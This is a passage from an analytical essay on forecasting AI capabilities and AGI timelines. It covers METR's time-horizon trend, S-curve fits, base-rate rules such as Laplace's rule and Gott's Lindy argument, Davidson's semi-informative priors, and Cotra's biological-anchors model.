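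Other work from 2024 suggests that some thresholds are real. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on certain tests, models do no better than guessing until their error on text falls below a threshold, even when the researchers use a smooth measure. Forecasters can predict when a model will reach that error, but they have to find the threshold by experiment. Charlie Snell and colleagues predicted some jumps by training small models specially on a task. These models make the jump earlier, and the researchers used the pattern to predict when ordinary models would follow. Their method worked for models trained with up to about four times as much computation, compared with ten thousand times for predictions of GPT-4's error.

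### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon partly avoids this difficulty by using many tasks of different lengths, so no single jump matters much. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's version, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest takes a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data between formats, and an eight-hour one is to make a financial program run thirty times faster.

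The researchers first collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate where nobody's time was available. Each AI then tried each task about eight times. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each AI, which can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The AI itself may take far less time than this, because the horizon measures how hard a task is and not how long the AI works.

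Horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. An AI with a two-hour horizon at 50% success would then have an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). That is faster than any of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies improved. Among those technologies, the faster ones tended to improve less steadily, which is a reason to expect uneven progress in AI if it follows their pattern.

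Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in the forecast. A horizon that doubles every $d$ days grows by a factor of $2^{730/d}$ in two years, which is about 11 for a doubling time of seven months (213 days) and about 63 for four months (122 days). A two-hour horizon would grow to about 22 hours at the slower rate and more than three working weeks at the faster one.

Which figure to use depends on where the trend starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks, gives three:

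| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300 times |

The data don't show whether a forecaster should use the first row or the last. The last is based on fewer models, but the first gives equal weight to a period when companies built AI quite differently.

The latest results favour the faster rates. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's chart with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Extrapolating from o3's 110 minutes gives 12 hours by November 2026 with a seven-month doubling time, and about 50 hours with a four-month one. The reported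 figure is roughly 40 hours.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from 40 hours takes about two more doublings, which would happen by mid-2027 at the current pace and by early 2028 even at the old one. Their extrapolation was too cautious, but someone who had refused to extrapolate would have been much more wrong.

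### How firm the horizons are

The longest horizons are the least certain. In the January 2026 version, only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable. The tasks added in November were meant to fix this, but their lengths are partly estimates too.

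METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much the analyst's choices can move a single result, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes marked as a success | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has never published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Rough correction for errors in human times | about 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |

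In the second row, giving the model better marks counterintuitively shortens its 50% horizon. Under the original marks, the model sometimes fails very easy tasks. To allow for those failures, the fitted curve has to slope more gently, which also raises the model's predicted chance of success on very long tasks. Without the failures, the curve falls more steeply, so the 50% horizon shrinks while the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

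The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons. If every human time is too long by a factor of $k$, every horizon is too long by the same factor, but the growth rate stays the same. The error only shifts the date of a milestone, by $d \log_2 k$, where $d$ is the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that differences between the people METR timed could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, this moves a milestone by about five months. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. It could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

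The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that ten times the human time does not mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that progress in ability can be uneven even where the line on METR's chart is smooth, and that nobody knows how human time relates to difficulty for tasks that take weeks.

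METR's tasks also suit newcomers. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally looked after the code, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. Models did worse on messier tasks as well, though they improved at a similar rate. The November update added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. (What a score means outside the test is a subject of its own.)

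### The S-curve of early 2026

Exponential growth can't last forever, so many critics expect AI progress to follow an S-curve, which starts out exponential, then slows and levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models. The fitted curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

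The standard S-curve is

$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}},$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ the turning point and $r$ the early growth rate. At the turning point the curve has reached exactly half its ceiling. METR's figures for models released around June 2025 were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so the curve must have levelled off at somewhere between three and four hours.

Models soon passed the likely ceiling. In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the paper's list of models ends with one from November. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is more than ten times the ceiling.

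Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, which developers began to train separately in 2024. The first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. They suggest that a series of S-curves can look like an exponential as long as a new technology arrives whenever an old one stops improving. The model stayed close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's November update showed no such slowdown, which counts against the model, though four months is a short test.

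The first curve failed partly because of how they fitted it. They minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of two seconds is wrong by a factor of thirty but by less than a minute, so the early models hardly affect the fit and the curve's shape depends mostly on the last few. The paper reports a squared error of 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but its writers accept that this comparison is unfair because METR's curve was never meant to minimise that error. They presented their work as a demonstration that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and called continued exponential growth plausible.

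METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data, and its reason is sound. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. When an S-curve has reached a fraction $f$ of its ceiling, it is lower than the exponential it started out as by the same fraction $f$, so it is 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at half. METR's uncertainty about a single model is often a factor of two in each direction. One model's score therefore couldn't reveal a slowdown until AI was about halfway to the ceiling, and by then less than one doubling would be left. Several models together would reveal it sooner, but a straight line on METR's chart is still only weak evidence that the ceiling is far away.

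Scott Alexander replies to the paper in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, listing it first among S-curves that people announced too early. Next are official forecasts of solar power, which predicted year after year that growth would level off while it kept rising, and then United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly predicted that the fall would slow down. He argues that all exponentials end, but that they have no special reason to end when somebody analyses them. In his view, anyone who predicts a ceiling should either explain what will cause it or accept a neutral default, for which he uses the Lindy rule.

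His list consists only of failures, so it can't show how often people who predict a slowdown are right. He gives one counterexample himself. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to jets, but has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976. A forecast made that year by extending the curve would have been too high ever since.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

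METR's chart depends on one set of mostly software tasks, while the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks. The index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, then uses an S-shaped curve to turn the gap between them into an expected score on that benchmark. Because many models' benchmarks overlap, the index can compare even two models that never took the same test, and it keeps working when an old benchmark becomes too easy. Unlike a two-hour time horizon, which describes a kind of task, an index score of 160 has no everyday meaning and only places a model relative to others.

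A sudden high score on the index can be hard to interpret. Suppose the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, and a new model scores five points above that trend. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate.

If a rival company's model soon matches the score, the score is less likely to be a fluke. But even two such scores aren't enough to tell whether progress has sped up for good or jumped once and will continue at 14 points a year. The two forecasts differ by only a few points at first. If the rate has risen to 20 points a year, they will differ by six points after twelve months, about the size of the jump itself.

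Some people extend METR's trend to models that METR hasn't tested by converting index scores into time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the converted horizons with data on how AI performs in OpenAI's and Google's own work. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This comparison shows that the index trend is a poor substitute for measuring the work itself, but not that the trend is wrong.

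### Does a trend need a known cause?

Many critics would object to all these curves, however well they fit, because they think a past pattern gives no reason to expect more of the same unless the forecaster knows what produces it. In 1912 Bertrand Russell gave the example of a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The chicken had excellent data on its feedings but did not know why the man was feeding it.

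For decades, the clock speed of computer chips, the number of steps they perform each second, rose exponentially. Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz eventually, but never sold one faster than 3.8 gigahertz. Speeds had been able to rise because smaller transistors used less power, so a faster chip didn't overheat. Once transistors were so small that they leaked current, shrinking them no longer saved enough power to prevent overheating. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. Both trends had looked equally reliable, and only someone who knew what caused them could have told which was about to end.

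Ge and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They argue that anyone who extends METR's trend is counting on new breakthroughs as large as reasoning, and that we can't tell from the curve whether those will come. Wright's law supports Demski's point that progress should slow when companies can no longer afford to keep multiplying their spending.

Alexander agrees that the best forecasts come from understanding the process, and that nobody fully understands why scaling laws work. But some of the causes behind the trends are known. Forecasters can study data centres, chip supply and budgets. Some extend the trend in effective compute, which counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as well as computation, instead of the trend in test scores. This doesn't amount to a theory of intelligence, but it gives forecasters some knowledge of what drives the trend, which Russell's chicken lacked.

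The technology studies also weaken the argument that we must know what causes a trend before extending it. Farmer and Lafond used no information about how any technology worked, and their sample included trends that changed abruptly. Those changes added to the forecast errors but weren't common or large enough to make the forecasts useless. AI may be too unlike polystyrene or beer for this result to apply, but that is a claim about what drives AI progress, and it needs support.

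Not knowing why a trend holds matters more the further ahead it is extended. Suppose a trend has a 10% chance each year of breaking for reasons nobody foresees. It then has a 90% chance of lasting one year, 81% of lasting two and only 35% of lasting ten. At that rate, a forecaster who extends METR's curve to the end of 2027 can reasonably ignore most of the gaps in our understanding of intelligence, but by 2036 the curve will more likely than not have broken.

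## Base rates and rules for near-total ignorance

Even a forecaster who accepts that intelligence is a mystery and distrusts every curve fitted to test scores knows roughly when people began trying to build AGI and that they haven't succeeded yet. Several simple rules turn these two facts into a probability.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what chance someone should give the sun of rising tomorrow if they knew only that it had risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A forecaster can apply this to AGI by treating each year of research as a trial with an unknown chance $p$ of success. Someone who knows nothing about $p$ might regard every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

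After $n$ years without AGI, high values of $p$ look less plausible, because the chance of failing $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Weighting each value of $p$ by that chance and taking the average gives the probability of AGI in the next year:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

Most people date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. After 70 years, the chance for the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. For longer periods, the forecaster multiplies the yearly chances of failure, and most of the terms cancel:

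$$\frac{71}{72} \times \frac{72}{73} \times \dots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{71}{81}$$

The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

The philosopher Norton recounts that Laplace used his own result to calculate the odds of another sunrise. Laplace assumed that history went back 5,000 years, or about 1.8 million days, which put the odds at about 1.8 million to one in favor. He added that the odds are far better for anyone who understands why the sun rises.

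The answer Laplace's rule gives can depend on how long a trial is. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows this with an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who counts in decades has seen one failure, and gives an earthquake in the next decade a chance of 1/3. One who counts in years has seen ten failures, and gives it 10/21, or 48%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first would have given an earthquake within a decade a 50% chance and the second 91%. As the trials get shorter, the chance of an event within the next $t$ years, after $T$ years without one, approaches $t/(T+t)$, the formula Sevilla and Erdil recommend. After 70 years without AGI, this formula gives a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years, compared with 12.3% for one-year trials, so the length of a trial hardly matters by then.

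The starting assumption matters much more. In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take could have seen that these estimates were too high, and the 12% still includes some of that excess.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, published in March 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson replaced the 50% with a number based on the history of technology. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet, and asked what that person should believe about AI timelines. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is stricter than the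 definition used here.

If the chance of success in the first year is $1/M$, the chance of AGI within $t$ years, after $n$ years of failure, is

$$\frac{t}{M+n+t-1}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case $M = 2$. Davidson looked for a better value in four reference classes:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
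| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

He listed 11 successes in the most informative class, and they took a median of 75 years. His conservative estimate allows for failures, which the list leaves out. The data on conjectures were the best, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

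Davidson chose 1/300 as his best guess, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He then measured effort in other ways. Counting every 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as a trial raises the chance to 8%, because the field has grown unusually fast. Counting every 1% increase in the computation behind the largest AI system raises it to 15%. His overall estimate, which allows for the possibility that AGI can't be built, was 8% by 2036 (with a plausible range from 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100.

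Some of these inputs are now out of date. In his cautious scenario, Davidson assumed that companies would spend $100 million on their largest training run by 2036, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. In one of his calculations, Davidson found that replacing the $100 million with $100 billion raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 13%.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objects that AGI research had no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the method useless. Davidson agrees that research isn't really a series of identical trials, but argues that this makes little difference to the result. He also tried a model in which AGI takes several steps, each of unknown difficulty. Its yearly chance of AGI began much lower than the simple model's, but was within a factor of two of it after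 a few decades, because he assumed nothing about how many steps were left. This is a reasonable defence of the formula, but it doesn't help anyone choose the 1/300, which Davidson thinks could reasonably be at least three times higher or lower.

Davidson suggests catching numbers that are far too high by applying the same rule to other technologies. If Laplace's rule gives AGI a 12% chance in the next ten years, it must give the same chance to any other goal that researchers have pursued without success for 70 years. With ten such goals, a forecaster should expect 1.2 successes per decade. Davidson counted about ten transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build and expected fewer than half a success per decade, so Laplace's rule fails the test. His own 1/300 passes because it gives each goal a 2.6% chance, or about a quarter of a success per decade across all ten.

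### Gott's argument and the Lindy rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached nearly the same formula as Laplace from a different assumption, that people usually don't observe things at special moments. He published the argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose a process will last $T$ years in total, and you come across it at a random moment, when it is $a$ years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, $a/T$, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The process will end within $t$ more years if $T$ is less than $a+t$, which means that $a/T$ is greater than $a/(a+t)$. The chance of that is

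$$1 - \frac{a}{a+t} = \frac{t}{a+t}.$$

This is also Sevilla and Erdil's formula. When $t$ equals $a$, the chance is one half, so the process has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. This is the Lindy rule. Leaving out the first and last 2.5% of the process's life gives Gott's 95% range for the time remaining, which is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports how well the range predicted the runs of New York shows and the tenures of world leaders. Of the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day *Nature* published his paper, 40 had since closed, all within the predicted range. Of the 312 world leaders in power that day for whom he could determine whether the prediction held, 295 (94.6%) left office within the range.

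These successes are less impressive than they look because the range is so wide. For a leader who has served four years, it runs from five weeks to 156 years. The physicist Carlton Caves argued in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that critics should instead look at the high probabilities the rule gives to very long futures. For example, Gott was 46 when his paper came out, so the rule gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

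### The next two years and the next paradigm

Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post about S-curves. He dates the rapid improvement from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then $2/(7+2)$, or 22%.

His other Astral Codex Ten post, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, uses the rule to date the next major change in how developers build AI. The current paradigm rests on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which dates from 2017. It also rests on modern deep learning, which Alexander dates from 2010. Solving the formula for $t$ gives the wait that corresponds to any probability:

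| | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the present trend | 7 years | 2.3 years | 7 years | 63 years |
| Successor to the transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Successor to deep learning | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 144 years |

Alexander is answering people who say that AGI must be far away because language models can't become AGI. Even if they are right about language models, he argues, they should give a breakthrough as large as the transformer a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a new paradigm must be decades away. But a breakthrough of that size needn't be the one that AGI requires. If there is an even chance that it is, the chance of getting the required breakthrough in that time falls to about 12%.

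He also considers whether the next paradigm will be harder to find because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. He expects the growing number of researchers, and help from AI itself, to more than make up for this. He doesn't expect another five-year wait like the one between the transformer and ChatGPT, because companies spent most of that time acquiring computers, which they now have. Both points are plausible, but they rely on knowledge of AI, so they aren't forecasts from ignorance.

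Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average". Seven years is the median. The mean is the area under the curve that shows the chance of the trend surviving for $t$ more years, and that area is infinite:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{7}{7+t}\,dt = \infty$$

Under the rule, very long survival is likely enough to make the mean remaining life infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, starts instead from a mean remaining life that is proportional to age. This requires the chance of survival to fall faster. If the mean is exactly seven years, the chance of surviving another $t$ years is $\left(7/(7+t)\right)^2$, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 40%, compared with 22% under the original rule. A forecaster who knows nothing about AI has no obvious reason to prefer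 one version to the other.

### When to start the clock

All these rules need a starting date. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a later post by Davidson, advises starting when the event became much more likely than before. For AGI this could be 1956, or 2012, when a neural network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or 2017, the year of the transformer. The choice changes the chance of AGI within ten years a great deal under Laplace's rule, and much less under Davidson's version:

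| Clock starts | Laplace, next year | Laplace, next ten years | First-year chance of 1/100, next ten years | First-year chance of 1/300, next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1.4% | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 2012 | 6% | 40% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 2017 | 9% | 50% | 8.5% | 3.1% |

Someone who starts out thinking AGI is very difficult learns little from a few decades of failure to build it, so the choice of start date matters less to their forecast. Davidson even tried a start date of 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2%. Giving ancient years less weight, because technology advanced far more slowly then, raises the chance to between 1% and 7%.

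When no starting date stands out, Davidson recommends averaging over several. For Laplace's rule, the average of the three ten-year figures is 34%. He also says a forecaster can give less weight to dates that make the failure so far look surprising. Laplace's rule gives a chance of only 1/71 to 70 years of failure, but 1/10 to nine years, so this gives more weight to 2017 and raises the average to 43%. The correction will always favour the most recent date, because that date has had the least time to fail. A forecaster without a theory therefore still needs some view about when AGI became possible to choose the starting date, and the method was meant to avoid relying on such a view.

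An earlier start date lowers the chance of AGI soon, but it also lowers the chance that the present trend will end soon. If the trend began in 2012, its chance of ending within two years is 12.5%, and if it began with the reasoning models of 2024, the chance is 50%. An enthusiast could start the AGI clock in 2017 and the trend clock in 2012, and get a 50% chance of AGI within ten years and a trend that is unlikely to stop soon. A sceptic could start the AGI clock in 1956 and the trend clock in 2024, and get a 12% chance of AGI within ten years and a 50% chance that the trend ends by 2028. Both would be following the rules correctly, so choosing a start date raises the same problem as choosing a reference class.

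### Is the present a random moment?

Caves (2008) makes a more basic objection to Gott's argument in *Predicting future duration from present age*. Before you meet a dog, you have some idea of how long dogs live. Learning that this one is 12 rules out any lifespan shorter than 12 years, but it doesn't change the relative chances of the longer ones. Once you know the dog's age, it no longer matters whether you met it at a random moment. Gott's formula gives the right answer only if your original beliefs favoured no particular length of time, which isn't the case with dogs.

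Caves found six dogs over the age of ten in his department and offered Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott's formula gave each dog an even chance of living that long, which made these excellent bets for him, but he declined. Caves would have won all six. Gott answers that the rule is for a dog chosen at random, and Caves had singled out the oldest. He also wouldn't use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, since guests are there to see it begin. His answer defends the rule's 95% success rate across many cases, but an AI forecaster has only one case and already knows its age.

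Caves accepts that the rule is the "best bet" when a forecaster can't identify any relevant length of time. For AI, forecasters can identify several. Demski's argument that spending can't keep multiplying much beyond 2030 gives one, and the time it takes to build a data centre or a power station gives others. People can know these things without a theory of intelligence.

People also aren't equally likely to ask about AGI at every point in its development. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that interest grows as AGI approaches. If the number of people asking doubles every two years until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so in the last two years. Someone who assumes they are a random member of that group would conclude that AGI is probably very close, but people at every earlier stage of the growth would have concluded the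 same, and most of them would have been wrong. The estimate therefore depends on whether we treat the present as a random year or ourselves as random people among those who ask, and ignorance gives us no basis for choosing.

### Whether a default beats having none

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander challenged people who predict a ceiling to name its cause or accept the Lindy rule as a default. An inaccurate default is acceptable if it is better than having none.

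People who don't state a default forecast usually still have one. Someone who plans as if AGI can't arrive within ten years is in effect giving it a chance of zero, and someone who says "it could go either way" is in effect giving it 50%. Under the Brier score, whichever forecast is closer to the true chance does better on average. Laplace's 12% therefore beats zero if the true chance is above 6%, and beats 50% if it is below 31%. Outside that range, one of the unstated defaults does better, so anyone who recommends Laplace's rule needs some reason to think its forecast is roughly right.

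Alexander's argument is strongest against people who announce, without giving a cause, that progress is about to stop. They need a reason to put the chance of that happening in the next two years far above 22%. The same rule also limits people who expect the trend to continue, because it gives a seven-year-old trend a 78% chance of lasting two more years but only a 41% chance of lasting ten. A forecaster who is confident that the trend will last until 2036 needs a model too. The rule is a useful check on unsupported confident claims from either side, but the range from 12% to 50% for AGI within ten years is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

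### What the rules throw away

At the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gave a 13.3% chance of AGI within ten years. By the end of 2026, this had fallen to 12.3%. Over those six years, AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to completing tasks that take a person a week and solving a famous problem about fluid flow. The rule uses only the number of years without AGI, so it would have given the same 12.3% if AI research had made no progress since 2020.

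Davidson lists this omission as a weakness of his method. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It may now make them too low. The rules also assume that each trial has the same chance of success, but a commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that better technology should make AGI more likely every year.

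Even modest information can improve on a rule that uses only age. In May 1993, when Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, Gott's formula gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Using the two-term limit and the records of earlier presidents, Gott narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton served 2,795 more days. Gott agrees that such data can give better forecasts and recommends his formula when no such data exist. Caves adds that a forecaster usually learns more from watching how something develops than from any general belief about how long such things last.

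Davidson meant his figures as a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence. Suppose a forecaster decides that today's AI systems are ten times as likely to exist if AGI is less than ten years away as they are if it is further off. Multiplying the odds by ten raises Laplace's 12% to 58%, and raises the 2.6% from Davidson's best guess to 21%. The result depends on both the starting point and the factor of ten, and none of these rules can provide that factor. To choose it, the forecaster has to judge what a week-long programming task or a new mathematical proof indicates about the distance to AGI, a judgment the rules were supposed to avoid.

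## A forecast built from explicit parameters

A forecaster can make the judgment about distance explicit by estimating how far away AGI is and how fast AI is progressing, then dividing the distance by the rate of progress. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, which measures both in computation. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI and when somebody could afford that many.

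Her milestone was transformative AI, which she defined in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. An economy that used to double every 25 years would then double every two or three. Her calculation, however, estimates when a company could train a model comparable to a human brain.

### From a brain to a training run

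Most of Cotra's estimates start from how fast a brain computes. A brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires roughly once a second. Her central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations per second. She multiplied this by ten because the AI designs of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than brains.

Training takes far more computation than running the finished model, which has to work through a huge number of examples first. Going by the proportions of existing networks, a model that does $10^{16}$ operations per second would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters. Scaling laws suggested that it would need about $10^{13}$ examples. The computation for training is then

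$$C = F \times H \times D,$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $D$ is the number of examples and $H$ is the number of seconds of experience in each example. Cotra calls $H$ the horizon length. (It describes how a model learns, while METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do.) A model that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, so $H$ is about one second. If a model could only learn to run a company by running one for three years and seeing how it did, $H$ would be about 100 million seconds.

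Cotra considered horizons from one second to 32 years and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. For a horizon of 30,000 seconds, about a working day, the formula gives $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations. Cotra combined ranges of values instead of single numbers and got about ten times as many.

She also made three cruder comparisons. A human brain does about $10^{24}$ operations in 32 years, only ten times the number used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If that were enough, companies would already have been close to building transformative AI, so she multiplied the figure by about 10,000 and still gave it little weight.

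At the other extreme, she estimated how much computation evolution used to produce the human brain. Most animals with nerve cells are tiny worms, and perhaps $10^{21}$ of them are alive at any time. If each does $10^4$ operations per second, a billion years of evolution (roughly $10^{16}$ seconds) comes to $10^{41}$ operations. The remaining comparison assumes that a transformative model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

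### How growth decides the date

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She expected better methods to halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Together, these trends determine the growth of effective compute (computation adjusted for efficiency). If better methods halve the requirement every two and a half years, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

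$$2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2} \approx 2.5.$$

A quantity that grows by a factor of $g$ per year takes $k / \log_{10} g$ years to grow by $k$ powers of ten. At the prices Cotra expected, $1 billion would buy about $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 2025. The table shows when steady growth from that amount would reach each of her estimates, at her growth rate and at a factor of 12 per year, which is closer to what has happened since.

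| Comparison | Cotra's weight | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Year reached at 2.5 times a year | Year reached at 12 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% | $10^{28}$ | 2029 | 2026 |
| Brain, short horizon | 20% | $10^{32}$ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Genome | 10% | $10^{33}$ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain, medium horizon | 30% | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2045 | 2032 |
| Brain, long horizon | 15% | $10^{37}$ | 2051 | 2035 |
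| All of evolution | 10% | $10^{41}$ | 2061 | 2038 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts is enough. Her largest estimate is ten trillion times her smallest, but at the faster rate the corresponding dates are only 12 years apart.

Cotra's full model gives later dates than this simple division, partly because it limits how far spending and efficiency can rise. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

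### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that we can learn nothing about how people will build AGI from the amount of computation in a brain. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain's speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but nobody had built human-level AI. Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much computation people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computation AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for how much computation people would have.

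A typical nerve cell fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A computer can do billions of steps a second, one after another, so some tasks should take it far less computation than they take a brain. Yudkowsky expected AGI well before 2050 because he thought researchers would either succeed with existing methods or find better ones in the meantime.

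Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with much of this. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts that nobody is likely to build transformative AI in one giant training run, and that computation probably isn't the only obstacle. Companies also need suitable training data and ways for a model to practise difficult tasks. He uses the report to work out which probabilities are reasonable:

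| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
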